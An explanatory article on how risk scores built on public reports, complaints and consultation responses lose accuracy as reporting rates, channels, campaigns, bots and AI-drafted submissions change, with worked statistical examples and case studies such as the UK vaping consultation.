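# Risk scores that depend on public reports and consultations: how changing input makes them less accurate

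## What is a risk-scoring system, and where does public input enter it?

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, given as a number, of how likely a case is to have some bad outcome. Public bodies use these scores when they have more cases than their staff can handle, for instance more calls about children than their investigators can follow up. The score helps staff decide which cases to look at first.

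In many of these systems, the cases or the facts about them come from members of the public who chose to send something in, such as a complaint, a hazard report, a hotline call or a reply to a government consultation. The agency cannot choose who sends this input, and the mix of senders and messages may be quite different three years later. The model still reflects the older mix, so its scores can become less accurate even if nobody changes the model.

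### From past cases to a score

A developer starts with a file of old cases whose outcomes the agency knows. Each case lists the facts on record at the time (the features) and an outcome, 1 if things went badly and 0 if they did not. In logistic regression, a common method, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The computer adjusts the weights until those numbers fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model then uses the same weights to score new cases. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, write this score as ŝ(X), an estimate of the probability of the bad outcome Y given the features X.

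In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a tool of this kind in a Colorado county. Its developers fitted a logistic regression to about 500,000 child welfare referrals from 2010 to 2014 to predict whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The several hundred candidate features included the household's earlier contact with child protection, but not race or ethnicity. The tool showed its predictions on a scale from 1 to 20, which is easy to misread because risk does not rise evenly along it. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. The social workers knew that the scale was not linear, but they seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score.

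An agency can turn a score into a decision by setting a threshold and treating cases that reach it differently. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had an explicit threshold for a similar tool, which it added to its child welfare hotline in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a foster-placement score of 18 or more gave the call a "mandatory screen-in" label. Call workers then needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

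The Colorado county had no such rule. Teams of about five people looked at the score, discussed the case and had to agree on what to do. Even so, in a randomised trial, children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Other agencies work down a list from the highest score. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a restaurant inspection schedule of this kind. If staff time runs out before the end of the list, the point they have reached is the threshold in practice.

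### Discrimination and calibration

A fixed cut-off and a ranked list need different things from a score, and there are two separate measures to match.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases that end badly above those that don't. Suppose an agency looks back at five calls. Two ended badly, and the model had scored them 0.8 and 0.4. Three ended well, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each bad case with each good one gives six pairs, and the bad case has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The usual measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is this fraction, 5/6 or about 0.83. Ranking at random would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for the Colorado model and 0.72 for Allegheny's. They call 0.76 good, and it is by the field's standards, but it also means the model ranks about one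 pair in four in the wrong order.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual frequencies. If 100 cases all score 20% and about 20 of them end badly, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 35 end badly, the model understates the risk.

A model can keep one of these properties and lose the other. Halving every score in the five-call example leaves the order the same, so the AUC is still 0.83, but the probabilities are now half of what they were. An agency that works down a list would notice no difference, but one that flags calls using a threshold of 0.5 would go from flagging two of the five to flagging none.

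Past outcomes partly reflect what the agency did at the time, which complicates what the probability refers to. A family that got help and then did well is recorded as a case that ended well. Coston and colleagues point out that a model fitted to such records will underestimate the risk that similar families face without help. They argue that a screening tool should predict outcomes without an intervention, and that evaluators should measure its calibration and error rates against those outcomes.

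### Three places where public input enters

Public input can determine whether a case is scored. In Allegheny and the Colorado county, a call to the child welfare hotline triggers the scoring. Amsterdam began using a similar system for illegal holiday rentals in 2022 but no longer uses it. According to the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, the city's model calculated a risk for an address only when a neighbour or a rental platform reported it, and staff used the result to choose which reports to investigate first.

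In these systems, "the public" includes professionals whom the law requires to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, police officers and medical staff. They made about three quarters of the Colorado referrals. The caller's allegations did not affect the score, because the text of incoming calls never reached the servers where the model ran. The call triggered the scoring, but most of the score's predictive power came from the household's earlier history with the agency, much of which began with earlier calls.

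That history is an example of the second way public input enters a risk-scoring system, as a feature. Outside child welfare, Chicago's restaurant inspection model also uses public input this way. One of its sixteen features is the intensity of sanitation complaints near the restaurant over the previous 90 days (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*).

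Finally, public input can substitute for the outcome the model is meant to predict. A developer without inspection results may treat a complaint as proof of a problem and train the model to predict complaints. Allegheny's early tool did this in part. One of its two models predicted placement outside the home, and the other predicted another call to the hotline about the same child. The worker saw the highest score from either model for any child on the call. A family could therefore get a high score because someone was likely to call again, regardless of what was happening in the home. That version also used past referrals as features, so it had public input in all three places. A later description in *AI Mismatches* (2025) mentions only foster care placement within two years as the target.

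Complaints may not reliably show which buildings have violations. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg, 2017) used features like building age and boiler type to predict heat and hot water violations in New York apartment buildings, then compared the predictions with residents' complaints over one winter. In 13.8% of buildings, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. In another 5.4%, somebody complained but the model predicted no violation. The model was only 75% accurate, so some of these mismatches are surely prediction errors, and a landlord may also have fixed the boiler before an inspector came.

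*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence. It uses New York inspection ratings, excluding those from inspections prompted by complaints, and compares a model trained on residents' reports alone with one trained on both reports and ratings. The second model's predictions correlated 5.3 times more strongly with the actual ratings. If a neighbourhood sends in more reports, the count alone cannot show whether its streets are worse or its residents have a higher reporting rate, meaning that they report a larger share of the problems that occur. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) sets out a method for estimating reporting rates from the reporting data themselves, without inspections.

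### Standing channels and calls for views

Most of the examples so far involve a form of crowdsourcing in which people report events as they happen through a standing channel. New York's 311 service, the best-studied case, takes reports of non-emergency problems around the clock by phone, app or web. Kontokosta and colleagues mapped about 2.15 million service requests for 2016, and Balachandar and colleagues collected 9.6 million for 2021 to 2023, or about 3.2 million a year. The two datasets may not cover exactly the same types of complaint, but volume seems to have grown by about half. We can't tell from the totals whether the city had more problems or residents became more willing to report them.

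A public consultation is a time-limited call for views on a proposal. The European Commission's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act ran from July to October 2025 and, according to *Traceable by Design* (2026), drew 4,325 responses on subjects such as addictive design and subscription traps. A model builder can check a report of a pothole against what an inspector later finds, but an objection to a draft law has no such outcome to check against. Consultation responses also arrive in a single batch, often on a new subject, so there may be no earlier input to compare them with.

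Perhaps for this reason, the tools that governments use on consultations mostly sort responses by theme or stance, and do not predict any bad outcome. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is testing one on a few live consultations. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official record, a language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing, lists topics and matches responses to them, and the tool "makes no decisions". A similar tool at the Department for Transport has already processed 200,000 responses. The evaluations of both tools compared their output with human readers' judgements, which is a sensible way to test sorting but does not show how well the output would measure risk.

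It can come to work as one all the same, depending on what officials do with it:

- Flagging. The transport tool looks for rare themes as well as common ones, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). If a department had such a tool mark every response that mentions a safety hazard, so that a person reads those and skims the rest, the mark would be a risk score with a threshold already applied.
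- Prioritising. DSIT expects analysts to use Consult to see which responses they should explore further. With thousands of responses and a deadline, that is triage.
- Counting objections. If ministers treat the number of objections as a sign of how much trouble a proposal will cause, then the count is a risk score for the proposal.

Counting needs the most care because small sorting errors add up. DSIT found that its tool's labels matched a senior official's on about 85% of stances. Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time, both on objections and on everything else, and 100 of 1,000 responses are objections. It will find 85 of them but also mislabel 135 of the other 900 responses as objections, so it will count 220 objections instead of 100.

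Language models vary more in the themes they find in public comments than in how they classify commenters' stances. The UK government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* calls theme rankings "the key driver of policy recommendations", and reports that reviewers' corrections barely changed them in a Scottish test. But that test covered only one tool. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran four language models over 1,260 comments on a US food-assistance rule. All four got the stance right in 93% to 96% of a hand-labelled sample, yet the average number of distinct themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another. Some of that gap may come from wording, but one model may also split an objection into five small themes where another reports a single large one, and their rankings would then give readers different impressions of public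 opinion.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians write X for the input, Y for the outcome, and P(X,Y) for the probability of each combination of the two, such as a complaint about a cold bedroom together with a real heating violation. A model learns from cases drawn from one P(X,Y) and, after deployment, scores cases drawn from another. Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and a shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift.

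There are two ways to split P(X,Y) into parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The first version multiplies how often each kind of report arrives by how often that kind of report signals a real problem. The second multiplies how common real problems are by what people send in when there is one, or when there is none. The standard types of shift hold one part still and let another move:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A new phone app brings in many more pothole reports from cyclists, but a report with a given description is as likely as ever to be accurate.
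- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. A hard winter breaks more boilers, and tenants with broken boilers complain as often, and in the same words, as before.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. A city raises the legal minimum temperature, so a complaint about a bedroom at 65°F, which used to point to no violation, now points to one.

As a rule of thumb, the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the outcome and label shift when the outcome causes the input. Public reports mostly fit label shift, since a broken boiler causes the complaint. But the boiler's age is a cause of the breakdown, so a model that uses both inputs will not fit either assumption neatly.

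Label shift also requires that people with a problem keep reporting it as they did before, which is a strong assumption for public input. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings have broken heating, and only tenants in those buildings ever complain. If half of the 100 complain, 50 of the 950 silent buildings have broken heating, or 5.3%. If a publicity campaign gets 80 to complain, the figure falls to 20 of 920, or 2.2%. This is concept shift, because a silent building is now less than half as likely to have broken heating, even though the heating itself hasn't changed in any building.

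If the developer has used complaints as the outcome Y, the same campaign raises the share of "bad outcomes" in the data from 5% to 8%, even though the number of cold apartments does not change.

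## Why do the people who report or respond differ from the training data?

The number of reports depends on how often problems occur and what share of them the public reports. Training data made from public input reflects both factors combined, in one place over a few years. If either factor changes, new input will differ from the training data. The data also omits every problem that nobody reported, so it is incomplete even when the agency first uses the model.

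### Two processes behind one count

If the residents of a neighbourhood report 30 fallen branches in a month, it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether 100 branches fell and they reported 30% of them, or 40 fell and they reported 75%.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that if an analyst keeps only one report for each incident, no method can separate how often incidents occur from how often people report them, however much of this data there is. Criminologists face the same problem with arrest figures, which depend on both how much crime there is and how heavily the police patrol.

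As a workaround, researchers have mostly either assumed that problems are equally common everywhere, so that any difference in counts must come from reporting, or measured conditions themselves. *The Urban Commons* (2019), from the Boston Area Research Initiative, describes how researchers in Boston located 244 broken street lights and compared residents' reports with a city assessment of every sidewalk. Measuring conditions is much more convincing than assuming equal need, but it is expensive, and a survey of street lights doesn't show where there are rats or blocked drains.

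### How duplicate reports reveal the reporting rate

Liu and colleagues found a way to do without the outside measurement, using reports that an agency would normally treat as redundant. When a tree falls across a sidewalk, several passers-by may report it. The first report proves that the fallen tree exists, and the speed at which the others arrive shows how readily people in that area report that kind of problem. The procedure has four steps:

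1. Group the reports by incident. New York's parks department already does this for the tree problems it inspects.
2. For each incident, start a clock at the first report and leave that report out of the count.
3. Stop the clock when the agency inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum (100 days in the main analysis) if that comes sooner.
4. Add up the later reports for all incidents of the same type, and divide by the total time on the clocks.

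In symbols, with M for the number of later reports on an incident and s and e for the times when its clock starts and stops, the estimated reporting rate is

λ = ΣM / Σ(e − s)

If three similar incidents drew 2, 0 and 1 further reports over 10, 5 and 15 days, that makes 3 reports in 30 days, so λ is 0.1 a day. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the mean wait for the next one is 1/λ, or 10 days. The mean wait for the first report is the same, so the method estimates how long the problem had existed before anyone told the city, even though nobody observed that delay.

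The count must exclude the first report because an incident without one never enters the data. Including it would give 6 reports in 30 days, twice the true rate. The stopping time must not depend on reports still to come, because an analyst who ended every observation period just before the second report would always count zero. Liu and colleagues show that it may depend on reports that have already come in. This is useful because an agency may well send an inspector sooner after three calls than after one.

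The same model gives the share of problems that no one ever reports. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the street for ten days before a neighbour drags it away. With a reporting rate of 0.1 a day, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.1 × 10), or 37%. With a rate of 0.3 a day, it is 5%. If two neighbourhoods with these rates each had 100 such branches, the training data would include 63 from the first and 95 from the second. A risk model that treated reported problems as all the problems would learn that the second neighbourhood has about 50% more than the first.

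The tree incidents drew only 1.41 reports each on average. Some were unlikely to draw a second report, such as a request to prune a tree for building work, and officials may have marked other spots as already reported. In the fitted model, such incidents have an estimated share of 66%, so the estimated rates depend largely on the remaining third.

The method also requires witnesses to act independently. This is a reasonable assumption for potholes and fallen trees, but not for bed bugs or food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. A child welfare hotline would probably be a poor fit too, since a teacher and a doctor who know the same family may talk before one of them calls.

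### Which neighbourhoods report faster

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which yielded 81,638 usable incidents. They also analysed over 900,000 reports to Chicago's transportation and water departments.

In New York, people reported dangerous problems sooner, with a reporting rate for hazardous trees about 3.3 times the rate for illegal damage to trees. Reporting speed also depended on location. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the model's estimated average delay before the first report is 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For tree roots damaging a sidewalk or sewer, which are harder to notice, the delays are 111 and 221 days. The gap is wider between census tracts (areas with a few thousand residents each), with reporting rates in downtown Manhattan about three times those in Queens for the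 same kind of incident. Among the highest-risk incidents, the city has on average already fixed the problem in Manhattan by the time someone in another borough first reports a similar one.

Reporting rates in New York were higher where the population was denser, richer, whiter and more likely to have a college degree. They were lower where more residents were Black and where the median age was higher. Each association is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population is associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher, and the same increase in density with a rate 8% higher, so no single characteristic comes close to explaining a threefold gap. In Chicago, the associations for density and the Black share of the population were in the same direction as in New York, but those for some other characteristics were not, so an agency would be unwise to use another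 city's figures to correct its own data.

Balachandar and colleagues used their inspection ratings to compare how much New York neighbourhoods report when conditions are equally bad. As in the other study, neighbourhoods reported more if they had higher density, income, education or a larger white share of the population. Neighbourhoods with older residents also reported more, whereas they reported less in the other study. Older people may pay less attention to trees than to the other problems among the 139 types that Balachandar and colleagues covered, but neither study tests this. The findings on income, education, race and density are more secure because two methods with different weaknesses produced them.

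Liu and colleagues tested the duplicate method directly using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. For trees reported over the following days, the true delay was roughly the time since the storm. They sorted these incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. It was almost the same, 0.21, in a second test that used the time between the first and second reports of an incident. The method is therefore good for comparing areas or types of problem, but poor for estimating how long a particular tree has been in the road.

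### Who the reporters are

Unlike area-level studies, Boston's 311 records can show which residents report, because they carry an anonymous code for each caller. About 50,000 people a year, or roughly 8% of the population, used the system between 2010 and 2015, according to the Boston Area Research Initiative. Two thirds of those who used the traditional channels made only one report.

About four in five 311 reports concerned a place within 150 metres of the reporter's home, according to O'Brien, Offenhuber and colleagues' *How Citizen Attachment to Neighborhoods Helps to Improve Municipal Services* (2016), which linked a survey of 311 users to their reporting records and to public voting records. People who felt strongly about looking after their neighbourhood reported more, and over a wider area around their homes. Those who volunteered or voted were more likely to say they had also reported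 problems near work or on their commute, but such reports are a small part of the total.

The reports a city receives about a street therefore depend heavily on the few residents who care about its upkeep. If one of them moves away, the reports may stop even though the potholes remain. These findings also suggest that the people who complain and the people who respond to consultations may be different people. Someone who reports the broken light outside their door may have no interest in commenting on a draft transport plan.

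O'Brien and colleagues found that most of Boston's poorer neighbourhoods used 311 less than richer ones. Nearly a decade later, *Digital Service Delivery for Stronger Communities* (Alper and Eisenson, 2025) described the same pattern for lower-income communities and communities of colour. Both compare how much people use the service, without adjusting for how many problems they have. If poorer areas have worse streets, the gap in the share of problems reported is larger than the gap in use.

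### Consultations and the error of a self-selected sample

The duplicate method does not work for consultations, because an opinion has no first report or repair date, and there is no broken object for several people to notice independently. An official who treats the balance of responses as a measure of public opinion needs to know how much it differs from the balance of opinion in the whole population.

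Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for that error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, ρ is the correlation between responding and holding a given opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question that divides people evenly. If objectors and supporters are equally likely to respond, ρ and the error are both zero.

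If a city of a million people is evenly divided over a proposal, 28,000 of them respond to the consultation, and objectors are slightly more likely to respond (ρ = 0.02), the error is 0.02 × √(0.972/0.028) × 0.5, or about 0.06. About 56% of the responses would then object, although only 50% of the population does. The typical error of a random sample of n people is 0.5/√n, so on this question the 28,000 responses are about as accurate as a random sample of 72 people. The standard margin of error for 28,000 responses would be only about 0.6 percentage points either way, because it assumes random sampling.

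The correlation of 0.02 reflects a small difference in behaviour. In this example, 3.13% of objectors respond, compared with 2.47% of supporters. If a reminder doubled both rates, the city would receive 56,000 responses, and 56% of them would still come from objectors. Extra responses reduce the error only if they bring the ratio of the two rates closer to 1.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to respond, provided that their recorded answers are true. But nobody can calculate ρ from the responses alone, because it also depends on what the people who didn't respond think. To find ρ for its own consultation, a council would have to ask a good random sample of residents the same question, and it could then use that sample's answer directly.

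Researchers can calculate ρ afterwards if an official count provides the true figure. Meng did this for a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election and found that ρ, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump, was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

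### A measured case: the vaccine surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, checked three surveys against another official count, the Covid-19 vaccination figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The survey organisers invited people to take part and weighted the answers to match the population on some characteristics. A department has less control over who answers an open consultation, so there is little reason to expect consultations to do better.

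The largest survey, which the Delphi research group ran through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. At its worst, in April 2021, its estimate of vaccine uptake was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people. By late May it estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one dose, when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses came within roughly 4 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

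A similar survey in India was also inaccurate despite its size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

Part of the error in the American surveys came from who answered. The Facebook sample's share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and the survey's weights did not correct for education or race. Household Pulse corrected for both, but its estimate was still off by more than ten points. Its respondents must have differed from other people of the same education and race in some way related to vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship as one possibility. An agency that reweights consultation responses by age and postcode may have the same problem.

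A self-selected sample that gets the level wrong may still rank areas correctly, which is enough for an agency that only wants to know which areas come first. But how well the sample ranks them can evidently change within two months, and it can't be judged from the size of the sample's average error. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31. By May the correlation had reached 0.78, although the survey was overestimating state rates by at least as much as before.

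*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of this study, objects that no single number can summarise whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. It argues that Meng's correlation ignores sources of error other than biased sampling and cannot show whether a survey tracks trends well. This is a fair criticism of the correlation but a weaker defence of these surveys, because their errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May, so they also exaggerated the trend.

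The two sides agree that a growing correlation does not prove that people changed how they respond. Suppose vaccinated people are always twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. When 5% of the population is vaccinated, the survey will show 9.5%, an error of less than 5 points. When 53% is vaccinated, it will show 69%, an error of 16 points. Meng's correlation also rises by more than half, even though each group responds as it did before. The 16-point error comes from invented response rates, but it is close to the Facebook survey's actual error in May.

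Because of this, the bias of public input can't reliably be measured once and then subtracted. A correction calculated in January would have been much too small by May, even if response habits had stayed fixed, because label shift alone is enough to make the error grow.

Fixed habits can explain only part of the difference. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points. Seven of the eight early surveys underestimated the rate, but among all the surveys with a clear error, most overestimated it. If vaccinated people were always more likely to respond, that would push every survey in the same direction. Something else must therefore have changed too, perhaps the mix of surveys or the people willing to answer them.

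### What moves the gap over time

A new way of sending reports changes both how many arrive and who sends them. Boston introduced a smartphone app alongside its hotline and website. According to the City of Boston, the app accounted for 6% of service requests in 2010 and about 28% by 2014. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites 2016 research by O'Brien and others for a 33% increase in reports after the launch. A 33% increase would make up a quarter of the new total, close to the app's 28% share, so most app reports may have been additional reports rather than replacements for phone calls. However, the two figures may cover different years.

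The app also brought in a different kind of reporter. The Boston Area Research Initiative estimates that app users made 5.7 reports each, compared with about 2 for users of the older channels. App users also reported over a range of about 295 metres, while the range for the others was close to zero. Some of the difference arose because people who chose the app already expressed more concern for the community. After allowing for such attitudes, the differences shrank to about one report and 200 metres.

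The City of Boston says that the app raised participation among young renters, whom the older channels had underrepresented. *Coproduction of Government Services and the New Information Technology*, which examined a year of Boston requests from 2010 to 2011, found that poorer neighbourhoods used 311 less except by smartphone. It also found some indication that Hispanic residents may use the service less as requests move from call centres to the internet and smartphones. The app could therefore narrow the gap in use between richer and poorer neighbourhoods while widening the gap between Hispanic and other residents. By 2014, a model trained on Boston's 2010 requests would have been scoring input that came more than a quarter through a channel whose users were younger and reported problems farther from home.

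Other places may not see the same jump. Massachusetts paid for a similar app for its towns and cities, and uptake varied widely. Places where municipal staff used the app more had more regular reporters per head. An official in one town told researchers that residents had not taken it up. A model developer therefore cannot predict the change in input from the launch date alone.

Publicity and feedback can affect reporting even after a campaign ends. When Boston began telling app users that crews had finished the work they had requested, those users sent in more reports for up to 14 months after a message. To encourage reporting, O'Brien and colleagues recommend slogans that name the neighbourhood rather than the city, based on an experiment by one of them. A city that followed this advice in only some districts would raise reporting there, making those districts look worse than the others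 in its data.

Disasters change both how many problems occur and how people report them. On the day the storm Isaias hit New York, the parks department received 15,266 requests, against a daily average of about 200. Most of the surge must have reflected real damage, since the storm brought down a great many trees. But people reported the damage slightly sooner than the duplicate method predicted. Liu and colleagues think reporting behaviour changed because the damage was so extensive and because the city asked the public to report it. During such a storm, a model trained on ordinary months would receive reports of far more problems than usual, from people who were somewhat quicker to report them.

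Changes in the resident population are slower and harder to see. If richer graduates replace poorer tenants in a neighbourhood, the New York results suggest that its reporting rate will rise even if its streets stay the same. This is inferred from differences in reporting between places over the same few years, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that income or education causes those differences. Newcomers might take years to report like their neighbours, or never do so.

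AI tools have also made submissions easier to write, so their number can rise without any new problems being reported or any new people taking part.

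## How do bots, organised campaigns and AI-written text change what is submitted?

If submissions to an agency double, the extra ones may be invented, come from more real people, or be a mix of the two. The number can also stay the same while people start describing the same problems in different words. Each of these changes affects a model's input differently.

Suppose a housing office receives 100 complaints a month, and its inspectors confirm a violation in 60 of them. A model trained on these records will estimate a 60% chance of a violation for a complaint.

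- False submissions: A script sends in another 100 invented complaints. Inspectors would now confirm only 60 of 200, or 30%, so the model's estimate is twice the true figure.
- More submissions from real people: A chatbot cuts the work of complaining from an hour to a minute, and another 100 tenants complain, many of them about smaller problems. If inspectors confirm 30 of the new complaints, the overall rate falls to 45%, but the office also learns of 30 violations it would have missed.
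- Different wording: The same 100 tenants complain and inspectors still confirm 60 violations, but the letters are longer and cite the housing code. If the model has learned to treat legal language as a sign of a serious case, it will give nearly all of them a high score.

All three cases are concept shift, because the same input now corresponds to a different level of risk. The office should still treat them differently, because throwing out the extra complaints would be right in the first case but would remove reports of 30 real violations in the second.

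### The UK vaping consultation of 2023

From 12 October to 6 December 2023, the UK government and the devolved administrations consulted the public on phasing out tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later and on restricting vapes. They received 118,756 responses. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), automated programs sent 90,835 of them, or 76%. The Department of Health and Social Care flagged and excluded those responses, then analysed the remaining 27,921.

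Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the episode for a short report in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using DHSC's publications and a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) sets out their findings. All but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions. More than 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and they gave social media as where the sender had heard about the consultation.

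The flagged responses would have reversed the result on disposable vapes. Among the other respondents, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them. If DHSC had counted every response, 81.3% would have been opposed. Results on most other questions would have barely changed, because the bots skipped them. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), no earlier peer-reviewed study had shown bots interfering on this scale with a government's formal consultation on health policy.

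Maani and Gilmore could not verify DHSC's classification. The department refused their first request on grounds of cost and a narrower one under the exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released a summary table and a file of the answers, without the technical data about where they came from. It has not disclosed its exact detection methods. According to its published account, it flagged responses because the data did not fit the path that people take when they complete the form by hand, and because many responses were duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses.

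These are strong signs of automation, and DHSC is unlikely to be badly wrong about that. They are weaker evidence that none of the responses came from real people, because a campaign website that passed its visitors' answers on to the government's form could leave similar traces. There is no public evidence of such a site, but an outsider would need the technical data to rule it out. DHSC may also have missed some bots. If any of those came from the same campaign, real support for restrictions was higher than 79.6%.

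The Guardian described the senders as AI bots and the episode as an attempt to use AI to derail health policy. The study does not identify the technology that generated the responses, and nothing in the answers shows that anyone used a language model. DHSC told the researchers that every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice selections, so the bots did not need a language model to write text. A short script that sends the same data repeatedly can tick the same boxes 90,000 times, and programmers could write one long before ChatGPT. Someone may have asked a chatbot to write the script, but the responses would look the same either way.

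The lack of text in the bots' responses also limited the damage they could do. DHSC used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups responses by the words they contain, to find themes in individuals' written comments. If DHSC had caught none of the bots, they would have reversed the count on disposable vapes but added nothing to those themes. A campaign that used a language model to write comments could distort both the count and the themes.

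Nobody has established who sent the responses, and Maani and Gilmore say they could not identify a source or sponsor from the information they received. They say the scale and one-sidedness of the activity suggest a coordinated campaign, consistent with the tobacco industry's past efforts to influence consultations.

### Campaigns with real people behind them

Campaigns could flood a consultation before AI tools existed. Maani and Gilmore cite an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns, leaving only 2,444 others.

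If a real person agreed to each campaign response, an official can reasonably count it as that person's view. But a template that 100,000 people sign contains only one set of arguments. A tool that ranks themes by the number of responses will put those arguments at the top, and the ranking will depend on how many people the organisers could reach.

AI-written text makes it harder to tell a campaign by real people from one with invented senders. Torbidoni (2026) reported in July that two Dutch broadcasters had alleged that AI had generated one in three responses to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco laws. The broadcasters pointed to the tobacco company Philip Morris International, which replied that it was "committed to facilitating participation". In principle, both sides could be right. If a company gives its customers a tool that drafts responses, real people may send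 AI-generated text, so the share of AI-written text doesn't show whether the senders exist.

The timing of responses and the names attached to them can be more informative. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* describes thousands of largely anonymous responses that arrived in the last hours of a consultation and repeated tobacco industry arguments. It also describes apparently fake submissions in the names of public health experts. An official can ask a named expert whether they sent a response, but can't check an anonymous response this way.

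Some accusations of bot interference may be wrong. An opinion piece in The Critic disputes the claim that bots interfered in a European consultation on taxing vapes. It cites an analysis by Clearing The Air, a website about harm reduction, which found very little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. This is decent evidence against the use of a crude script like the one in the UK consultation, but much weaker evidence against the use of a language model, because someone could generate thousands of differently worded versions of one argument and submit them gradually.

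Bots can also distort results without favouring one side. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* compares suspected bots with probable humans in surveys about patients' health and care. The probable humans were more likely to choose the most favourable answer, while the suspected bots tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. Suppose patients rate one clinic 4.6 out of 5 on average and another 3.8. If a quarter of the responses for each clinic come from bots that always answer 3, the averages become 4.2 and 3.6, and the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6. These ratings would make it harder for a model to distinguish good clinics from bad ones, and because the clinics stay in the same order, no sudden reversal would alert anyone to the problem.

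### Surges that officials attribute to AI

For evidence from beyond consultations, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for government services where AI tools may have caused a surge in demand. They covered 13 areas of government in each country, including courts, benefits, complaints and public participation. A language model with web access first proposed 2,288 candidate services. Further model calls researched and reviewed the candidates, and one of the researchers made the final decision on each. To enter the dataset, a case had to meet three conditions:

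1. There was a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
3. The government or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases from 11 countries met all three criteria. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

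The number of submissions rose in 60% of the 84 cases, their complexity rose in 90%, and both rose in 50%. In 34 cases, submissions became more complex without a recorded rise in volume. For example, people may have sent longer letters with more legal arguments. In 87% of cases, the explanation was that language models made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, which people then submitted themselves. Schmitz and colleagues had not yet seen evidence of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

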